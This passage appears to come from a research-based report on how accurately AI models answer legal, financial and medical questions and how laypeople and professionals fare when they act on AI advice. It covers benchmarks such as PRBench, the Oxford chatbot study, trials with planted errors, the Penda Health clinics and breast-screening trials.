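*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that the data company Scale AI built with 182 lawyers and finance specialists. They wrote 500 questions on law and 600 on finance, based on their work or on what clients ask them. Each question's writer also wrote 10 to 30 criteria for judging an answer, each worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for mistakes. Another language model decides which criteria an answer meets. It agrees with human experts 80.2% of the time, about as often as two experts agree with each other, according to Scale Labs' *PRBench Legal*.

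An answer's score is the share of the maximum points it earns, so a model's average score isn't the percentage of its answers that are right. Suppose the criteria for the New York tenant's question give 10 points for the ten-day deadline, 9 for explaining the heating defence, 6 for advising her to gather proof that she complained, and 5 for telling her where to find free legal help. An answer that omits only the deadline earns 20 of 30 points, or 67%. That is higher than any model's average on the legal questions, but the tenant could still miss the deadline and lose her home.

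| Model | Legal score |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 61.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 49.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 43.1% |

The best legal score in 2025 was 50%. In finance, the best score has risen from 51% to 59.5% on Scale Labs' current ranking, which Muse Spark 1.3 also leads. But newer models don't always do better, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores almost seven points below GPT-5 Pro, which came out a year earlier. This may be because longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, so a concise model may lose points without giving worse advice. A law firm can't tell from the ranking whether this is the reason, so it should test a new model on its own work before switching.

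Readers also have reason to be careful about the top of the ranking. Meta, which makes Muse Spark, bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. The 1,100 questions are public, so any developer could train on them. Scale keeps a private set to detect this, and results on it would be more convincing.

Scores fall sharply when a test gives no credit for partly finished work. In results listed by Snorkel AI for MBABench 2.0, which has AI agents build financial models in spreadsheets, the best system passed only 15.8% of the 101 tasks. The work differs from PRBench's, but the scoring probably explains part of the gap. If a task has seven requirements and a system meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it averages 90% under partial credit but meets all seven only 48% of the time, and the second figure matters more to someone about to act on the spreadsheet.

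### Health questions

OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, the leading health benchmark, works in a similar way. Its developers selected 525 tasks across 26 specialties from 15,079 conversations between physicians and AI models, according to *MDIA* (2026). Physicians wrote the criteria for each task. The scoring adjusts for answer length because length can influence automated grading, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

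Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who built the test, also had physicians answer every task. The physicians worked in their own specialties and had unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4 outperformed them when running inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for health professionals. It scored 59 in that setup and 48.1 by itself, according to Wizwand's listing, *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)*. The physicians also ranked below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 43.8. By May 2026, a system called MDIA, in which several AI agents work on each case, had reached 62.7.

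These results are good evidence that current models can write better answers to doctors' questions than doctors do. But the developers deliberately chose difficult tasks, and in about a third of them physicians were trying to make the model fail, so the results don't mean that doctors get more than half of their cases wrong. The users in the test are also clinicians, and a patient asking about a headache may not know to mention how suddenly it started, as a doctor would.

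### Rules with nested exceptions

Benefits, insurance and immigration decisions often depend on rules of the form "A is required, unless B applies, unless C overrides B". For example, a pilot might need a new medical certificate unless she has flown 1,000 hours, but a crash in the past year cancels that exception. A pilot with 1,200 hours and no crash in the past year doesn't need one.

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested eight models on 225 cases under four sets of rules. Two sets came from UK immigration law, and the other two were invented rules for certifying spacecraft and insuring construction work. The models had the full text of the rules. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right. The researchers then ran each of the seven failed cases ten more times, and the model got all 70 wrong. Asking it again, or taking a majority vote, would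 not have exposed the errors. Every error in that first round was a rejection of an applicant or claim that met the rules.

The researchers tried to fix this by telling the model to consider each exemption separately. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now wrongly accepted 20 cases, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. An institution that checked only for wrongful rejections would have thought the new instructions worked.

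By April, the same model was wrong on only 1.5% of the spacecraft cases. GPT-5.4 had also improved from 96.6% to 100% on the construction insurance cases, with no announced change of version. These changes happened to be improvements, but a bank or insurer that had validated either model in March was unknowingly using one that behaved differently a month later. Such changes are a stronger reason to repeat tests regularly than the original errors, most of which have disappeared.

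Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which sells a competing approach in which a language model turns the rules into code, people check the code, and conventional software applies it to each case. This system agreed with the expected answer in all 225 cases, which is unsurprising because it runs the rules exactly as written. It was also more accurate than three leading models on 949 cases from an independent legal benchmark. Despite the researchers' commercial interest, the approach makes sense for fixed eligibility rules, because experts can check the code once instead of checking thousands of decisions. It wouldn't help with questions that no set of rules answers, such as whether to accept a settlement.

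### The Oxford study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when people without medical training use a model. They published the study in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 but collected the data between August and October 2024.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that might arise at home. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache on a night out. For each scenario, the doctors agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

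The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and listed the conditions behind that choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

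When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group chose the best action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

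### Where the information was lost

The researchers searched the conversations for the conditions the chatbots had mentioned. The results show that information was lost both in what people told the chatbots and in what they took from the replies.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation | User named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
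| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

The first loss occurred largely because users left out important facts. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that in 16 of them the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Users supplied more of it later in seven of those 16. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot was likely to suggest.

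The models contributed to this loss too. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss occurred when users chose among the chatbot's suggestions. Chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant. They were therefore only slightly better at choosing than someone picking from the suggestions at random. One user explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

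A more knowledgeable model would not solve this by itself. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but users named one in their final answers at most about half as often. If a newer model mentioned one in 95% of conversations and users still named one half as often, they would do so about 48% of the time, roughly the same as the control group.

Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for testing with people, would not have predicted these results. The researchers gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and some models scored above 80% on topics where their users scored below 20%. When AI models played the patients in place of the participants, they named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did well in different scenarios than people did.

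The study has limits. Its participants were imagining an illness, so they had less reason to take care than someone with a real headache, and they couldn't notice symptoms that the scenario left out. But a frightened patient might reason less well than they did. The ten scenarios mostly concerned common conditions, which people may already know how to handle, and a chatbot could be more useful for rare ones.

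### Tests with newer models

The three models in the Oxford study are now well behind the best ones. No one appears to have published a repeat of the study with ordinary users and the models of 2026, though newer studies have tested parts of the question.

Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test resembled an exam because it forced the model to choose one of four letters and stopped it from asking questions, which a patient wouldn't do. They compared exam-style prompts with messages written the way patients write, using five models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their objection is fair, and 51.6% shouldn't be read as the error rate that patients experience. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote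 the patients' messages themselves, so their test can't show what real patients would leave out.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers and judged urgency best. But all three models rated some urgent cases as less urgent than they were and made major safety errors, particularly in the acute and high-risk scenarios.

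Software could reduce the first loss by asking for missing facts. A separate Scale Labs test measures whether AI agents notice gaps in what they know and ask about them. The best model, Muse Wonder 1.0, scores 79.7%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3%. The test doesn't involve medical conversations, but the Oxford chatbots needed the same skill.

Products designed for assessing symptoms may already do better than general chatbots. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment…*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that looked at the care patients using an AI symptom checker intended to seek and the care they received. Using the tool reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. Symptom checkers typically take the user through a series of questions, so the patient doesn't have to know which facts matter. The result is a reason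 to judge each AI health product separately.

### Whether people can judge the advice they follow

People could protect themselves from poor advice if they could recognise it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated three models' answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, but the laypeople rated all three models about equally well. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. Ten laypeople are too few to represent the public, and their average age was only about 25, but the result fits the Oxford participants' difficulty in choosing among suggestions.

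Schneiders and colleagues did similar research on legal advice in *Objection Overruled!* (2025), running three experiments with 288 laypeople and advice from a language model and from lawyers. When people didn't know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on the model's. In another of the experiments, people could tell the two apart better than chance. Being able to recognise AI text therefore doesn't necessarily make people more cautious about it. Willingness to act was self-reported, though, and a tenant facing eviction might check the advice more carefully before acting.

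*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which 572 people entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would keep and how much they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither changed how they divided the money.

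This is reassuring about one kind of influence, but it doesn't show that people would ignore AI advice about a pension. People deciding how much to give to charity can rely on their own values. The woman of 58 with a share fund is asking because she doesn't know enough to decide, so she is less able to question a confident answer. An experiment on financial advice would need to include some wrong recommendations and measure how often people followed them.

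### How many people act on AI advice

Surveys give some idea of how many people AI advice reaches, but they can't show whether the advice was good. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Of these, 48% had followed the advice and 19% had cross-checked it. Both shares were lower than for search engines and health websites. A sample of 63 is small, and chatbots have become much more popular since.

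The best recent figures on finance come from the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, for which a polling firm surveyed 5,026 people in Britain with bank accounts in April 2026. Of those who had shopped for or used a financial product in the past year, 17% had used AI to help. Between 62% (for credit cards) and 80% (for home insurance) of these AI users compared its advice with other information, and between 14% and 25%, depending on the product, followed its suggestion. If these answers are accurate, on the order of a million British adults followed AI advice about a financial product within a year.

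The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a July 2026 survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. Of these, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio, 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. The survey also found that 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based only on AI output.

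In the April survey, only 26% of consumers called AI tools a reliable source of financial information or advice. The two surveys asked different questions of different groups, so they don't show that trust doubled in three months. In April, about 35% of people aged 25 to 44 considered AI reliable, compared with about 12% of those over 65.

Many people overestimate the protection they would have if the advice failed. Among the young investors, 44% believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% expected compensation from an official scheme if it went wrong. In the April survey, only 40% knew that they would have no formal way to seek redress over investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot. About 41% of those who used AI for their personal finances chose at least one protection that doesn't exist, compared with 21% of all consumers.

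General warnings are unlikely to do much to change this. Among the young investors, 73% already knew that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood that they should check its sources. But an investor can't identify the wrong answers just by knowing that some exist. More people may also want to hand decisions over to AI. According to the FCA's *The Mills Review*, one in five UK adults is open to letting AI make financial decisions for them, especially about debt, pensions and investments.

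### Gates where no professional reviews the output

When no professional reviews the output, the user is the only reviewer. The Oxford results suggest that lay users catch few wrong suggestions (a low catch rate) and discard many right ones (a high false-override rate). A company shouldn't rely on its customers to notice errors unless it has measured how often they do.

The most useful system-level requirement would be a randomised trial that measures the final decisions of people using the product. The control group should use whatever people use now, because the argument for access depends on the product doing better than that. Adam Mahdi, who co-led the Oxford study, said in a University of Oxford statement (2026) that such testing was comparable to clinical trials for new medicines.

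These trials would cost far less than drug trials. The Oxford researchers paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, and collected their data in under eight weeks. With 600 responses per group, they could estimate the share of people who chose the best action to within about four percentage points. A developer could afford to repeat this after each major update, which matters because models can change without notice. But a trial of this size wouldn't rule out rare cases of serious harm. Even if none of 600 users were seriously harmed, the true rate could be as high as 0.5%.

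Output-level gates can deal with the two losses. Before recommending anything, the software could check that the user has answered essential questions, such as how suddenly a headache began, when a tenant received the court papers, or when an investor needs the money. If an answer is missing, it should ask for it or refer the user to a person. It could then give one clear next step instead of a list of possibilities, and check that the user understands it. Developers would need to test these changes with users as well, because a single recommendation makes a wrong answer easier to follow.

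For choices that are easy to reverse, such as picking a savings account, it may be enough to tell the user accurately that no compensation scheme applies. When a question involves a possible emergency or a court deadline, the software should refer the user to a nurse or a legal aid office, even if it is fairly confident.

No regulator currently requires such a trial of general-purpose chatbots, so the companies that make them decide whether anyone tests them with the public first. The FCA treats these chatbots as outside its rules unless a company sets them up specifically to give financial advice, and the FDA has no specific guidance on decision software for patients.

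## Experiments with professionals who receive AI advice

Doctors, lawyers and loan officers know far more about their work than the members of the public in the Oxford study, so they should get more from AI advice and notice more of its mistakes. In trials, they have usually done a little better with AI than without it, but they have also accepted many of its errors. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, and much of it involves models less capable than current ones.

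The trials use two main designs. In one, the professional sees the AI's answer before or while forming a view. In the other, the professional commits to an answer first and may revise it after seeing the AI's, so researchers can count how many revisions made the answer better and how many made it worse.

### Whether doctors decide better with AI

Access to a good model does not guarantee better decisions. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. Without knowing which group a doctor was in, graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without,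 a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The doctors had access to better answers than their own but gained little from them. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the researchers had refined its instructions, while the doctors wrote their own questions. The cases also supplied the relevant facts, and collecting those is much of a doctor's work.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and found the same pattern across many kinds of work. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, enough to lift a typical person to about the 74th percentile of those working alone. But people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse, on average, than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

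Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews (55% against 73%), and together they reached 69%. People were better than the AI at classifying birds (81% against 73%), and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is a problem for human review, because professionals may be least able to tell when the AI is wrong on tasks where it outperforms them, which is where the case for using it is strongest.

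Later reviews of doctors using language models found small or uncertain gains. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies covering 498 doctors. The average improvement would move a typical doctor from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found an average gain of about five percentage points in scores for diagnosis and treatment, but from only two studies. Its estimated range for the result of a new study runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

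Official certification does not guarantee that a model will improve doctors' decisions. Prof. Valmed, a language model with European certification for medical use, saved doctors time on rheumatology cases but did not make their diagnoses more accurate, according to RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

### When the advice is wrong

Researchers can directly measure how often professionals catch AI errors by planting errors in the advice. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale while seeing ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

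The 20% and 45% are catch rates. The false-override rate was also high, at almost 20%. By the break-even formula, the system would have to be wrong in more than about 28% of cases for even the most experienced group to remove more errors than it added. This measure is harsh because some differences in rating would not change a patient's care. Sánchez's review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), treats simulated readings like these as a signal to investigate and not as firm proof.

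In a larger trial, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Some clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia too readily in patients aged 80 or over. *From model failure to system harm* reports that the biased predictions cut the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with their accuracy without AI.

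Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor received six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The first group's average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9%, and the second group's was 73.3%.

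The first group also chose the right main diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, and the second group in 76.1%. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the second group reached the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. That is a higher rate than the radiologists achieved, but more than a third of the planted errors may still have led to a wrong diagnosis.

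The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, but their design cannot show how much of it that bias explains, because no group worked without AI. Doctors who received wrong advice also missed the help that correct advice gave the others, so some of them might have got the same cases wrong unaided. The 457-clinician trial avoids this problem because it measured unaided accuracy first.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice again lowered accuracy below the unaided level. It adds that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check. Fewer specialists are present on nights and weekends, so a hospital should separately measure how often the staff who will work those shifts catch wrong outputs.

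### When the professional decides first

Asking professionals to commit to an answer before they see the AI's should make them less likely to adopt the AI's answer uncritically. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared this order with the reverse, using 70 US clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group answered each case using ordinary sources, then read the AI's analysis and a comparison of it with their own, and could revise their answers.

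Clinicians who decided first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The difference between the two orders could have been chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone averaged 87%, so anything that made clinicians rely on it less was likely to lower their scores. None of the advice was deliberately wrong, so the trial does not show which order helps clinicians catch more errors.

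The second group answered before seeing the AI's advice, so Everett and colleagues could see what the AI changed. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Although scores rose on average, some patients in these written cases would have received worse care.

The trial also revealed a flaw in this kind of second opinion. The AI's list was meant to be independent, but in a sample of cases it included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Seeing the clinician's answer probably influenced the AI's. Developers could avoid this by having the model answer before it receives the clinician's diagnoses and revealing its answer afterwards.

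Deciding before seeing advice does not make people good at filtering it. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this at two clinics in Nigeria with 21 community health workers, who have three years of training and often work without a doctor. A worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model, and could then revise the plan. A doctor independently examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

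The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, but the doctors saw little or no improvement. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, which were about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's tests and prescriptions as towards them. Workers followed about a third of them, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

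The results for laboratory tests were similar. The feedback led workers to drop some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for urinary infection and anaemia. It did not significantly increase the number of cases of these conditions they would have detected. The workers knew that a doctor would see every patient next, so they may have taken less care than usual, but this applied equally to both versions of their plans.

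### Two studies in Nairobi clinics

The largest test of a language model in everyday care took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, treat most of its patients. A tool called AI Consult checks the record as the officer fills it in, so the officer makes an initial decision before seeing the tool's advice. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the officer may ignore, and red for a safety concern that the officer must read before continuing.

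Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinical officers with and without an AI tool over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who rated a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the group with the tool, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. Among patients staff later called, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly all the researchers worked for Penda Health, which runs the clinics, or OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

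In a later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 Penda clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. These results make a large benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

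The officers' records did improve. Reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model.

Officers in this trial under-relied on the tool more often than they over-relied on it. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them wholly or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 72% of their responses were not justified. It judged 42 of the alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Agweyu and colleagues report that officers rejected 17 of these (about 40%), followed 16 in part and followed 9 fully. Officers rejected only about 22% of the safe and appropriate alerts, so they showed some ability to tell good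 advice from bad, although 42 bad alerts are too few to measure precisely how often they reject bad advice.

The Kenyan and Nigerian results suggest that trials may overstate the benefit to patients when they grade written records. A language model is good at making a note complete and consistent, but it cannot add a symptom that nobody asked about. In Nigeria, academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the AI-assisted versions, while doctors who had examined the patients saw little difference. In Nairobi, the records improved, but the patients' short-term outcomes did not clearly change.

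### Breast screening

The strongest evidence that AI can improve professional decisions comes from screening mammography. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI assigned most mammograms to a single reading and the highest-risk ones to two, and it marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

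Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which also cover *interval cancers*, meaning cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so AI was at least not clearly worse. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

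Per 100,000 women, this means that screening found about 140 more cancers, but there were only about 21 fewer interval cancers, and the second difference could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced years later, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless cancers.

Other studies used AI in different ways. The figures for AI-STREAM and ScreenTrustCAD come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and those for PRAIM from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

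| Study | What the AI did | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | Supported a single radiologist | 5.7 per 1,000, against 5.0 without AI |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Replaced one of two radiologists | 4% more, which could be chance |
| PRAIM, Germany | Supported radiologists in routine screening of 463,094 women | 6.7 per 1,000, against 5.7 without AI |
| Córdoba, Spain | Cleared low-risk mammograms by itself and supported the reading of the rest | About 15% more |

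The Córdoba trial went furthest, because the AI decided for most women. Its 31,301 participants each had their mammogram assessed both in the standard way and with AI, according to the abstract on cancer.fr. With AI, about two thirds of the mammograms were not read by a radiologist. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that nearly 15% more women were called back for more tests with AI, but the share of them who had cancer stayed about the same.

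These results are consistent with the experiment in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists. In that experiment, researchers planted many errors to measure what happens after one occurs. The screening trials measured the combined effect of right and wrong advice, each occurring as often as it does in practice. If an AI system is rarely wrong, radiologists can follow most of its errors and still find more cancers than before. Radiologists reading mammograms also have a narrow question to answer, and later tests can show who was right, whereas diagnosing a patient with a fever and a headache starts with working out which questions to ask.

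### Lawyers and judges

Trials of legal work have mostly used students. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz randomly gave law students access to GPT-4 for some legal tasks and not for others. The students worked much faster with it, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz and colleagues ran a similar experiment with newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). They had 127 law students complete six tasks, some with the reasoning model o1-preview, some with Vincent AI, which bases its answers on documents it retrieves from a legal database, and some with no AI. Both tools improved quality on most tasks and made students more productive. But work done with o1-preview contained more invented material than work done without AI, while work done with Vincent AI contained about the same amount.

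Invented material in finished work is an error the student missed. Retrieval seems to have helped by reducing the errors that reached students, rather than by making them more vigilant. Neither trial planted errors, so the share that students caught is unknown. Students working for a trial also have less to lose than a lawyer whose name is on a court filing.

Kosuke Imai and colleagues studied real decisions by judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, about whether to release people after an arrest and on what terms. In randomly chosen cases, the judge received scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a points system that uses a person's age and criminal record to estimate the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. In the other cases, the judge decided without the scores.

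The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what arrested people did afterwards. A later analysis by some of the same researchers found that the scores did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that decisions based on the scores alone would have been less accurate than the judge's. On this evidence, the judge was right not to give them much weight. The result also suggests that scores do not always drive the decisions of judges who see them, although that was the worry about COMPAS in *Loomis*. But the study covered only one county and decisions about release, not sentencing, and nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released.

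### Lenders and hiring staff

In an early randomised trial at a Colombian bank, described in a 2013 working paper, Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar varied whether and when loan committees assessing small businesses saw a statistical credit score. The scores made committees more productive and reduced the number of cases they passed up to managers. Committees also worked harder when they had not yet seen a score but expected to, so knowing that a score will follow may encourage people to examine the file properly first. However, the score was much simpler than today's AI, and the trial did not test whether committees noticed wrong scores.

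For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to make lending or hiring decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a discriminatory system, and others used one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender with the fair system, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews afterwards, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

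This kind of error is hard to catch one file at a time. If a system wrongly refuses 5% more women than men, each refusal may look reasonable, and only a comparison of many decisions reveals the pattern. Laws that rely on a trained overseer, such as the EU AI Act, will not stop this discrimination unless someone also checks the overall figures.

### What raised catch rates and what did not

Explanations of AI advice have helped less than hoped. In the trial with 457 clinicians, the biased model did slightly less damage when it highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, but the improvement could have been due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference on average. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations can even increase trust in wrong recommendations.

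Written reasons may work better than highlighted images because they give a doctor specific claims to verify. But according to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, researchers have mostly tested whether a model's diagnoses are correct and neglected how its explanations affect doctors' decisions.

General training may help people use good advice without protecting them from bad advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models when they are also trained in AI. But the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of such training and still followed many planted errors.

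Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi and colleagues gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors were told how accurate the model was on a standard test, and saw a traffic-light signal and a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation. Three language models from different families produced these ratings. The doctors who had this help scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

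The trial tested both kinds of help together, so it cannot show which one worked. The gain also covers all six cases, so it does not measure how often doctors caught wrong advice. Some may have rejected more wrong advice while also doubting some that was right. The traffic light depends on the other models detecting the error, so it would stay green for any mistake that all of them share. Even so, unlike a general warning, it gives the doctor a reason to check one recommendation more closely than another.

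How a warning appears also affects whether officers pay attention to it. An earlier version of Penda's tool gave feedback only when an officer asked for it, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. The later version ran automatically. In early tests, it showed red too often for missing details in patients' histories, so the developers raised the threshold for red to keep officers from ignoring the warnings. Korom and colleagues found that the tool had more effect after managers began actively encouraging its use. These changes increased attention to all of the tool's advice, including any that was wrong.

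*From model failure to system harm* describes another option, which is to withhold some AI recommendations to reduce automation bias. This is similar to deferral and likewise works only if the system can identify which of its recommendations are likely to mislead.

### Effects on skill

The best-known evidence that relying on AI erodes professionals' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI that marks possible growths on the screen helps doctors while it is on. Sánchez reports that in one randomised trial, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

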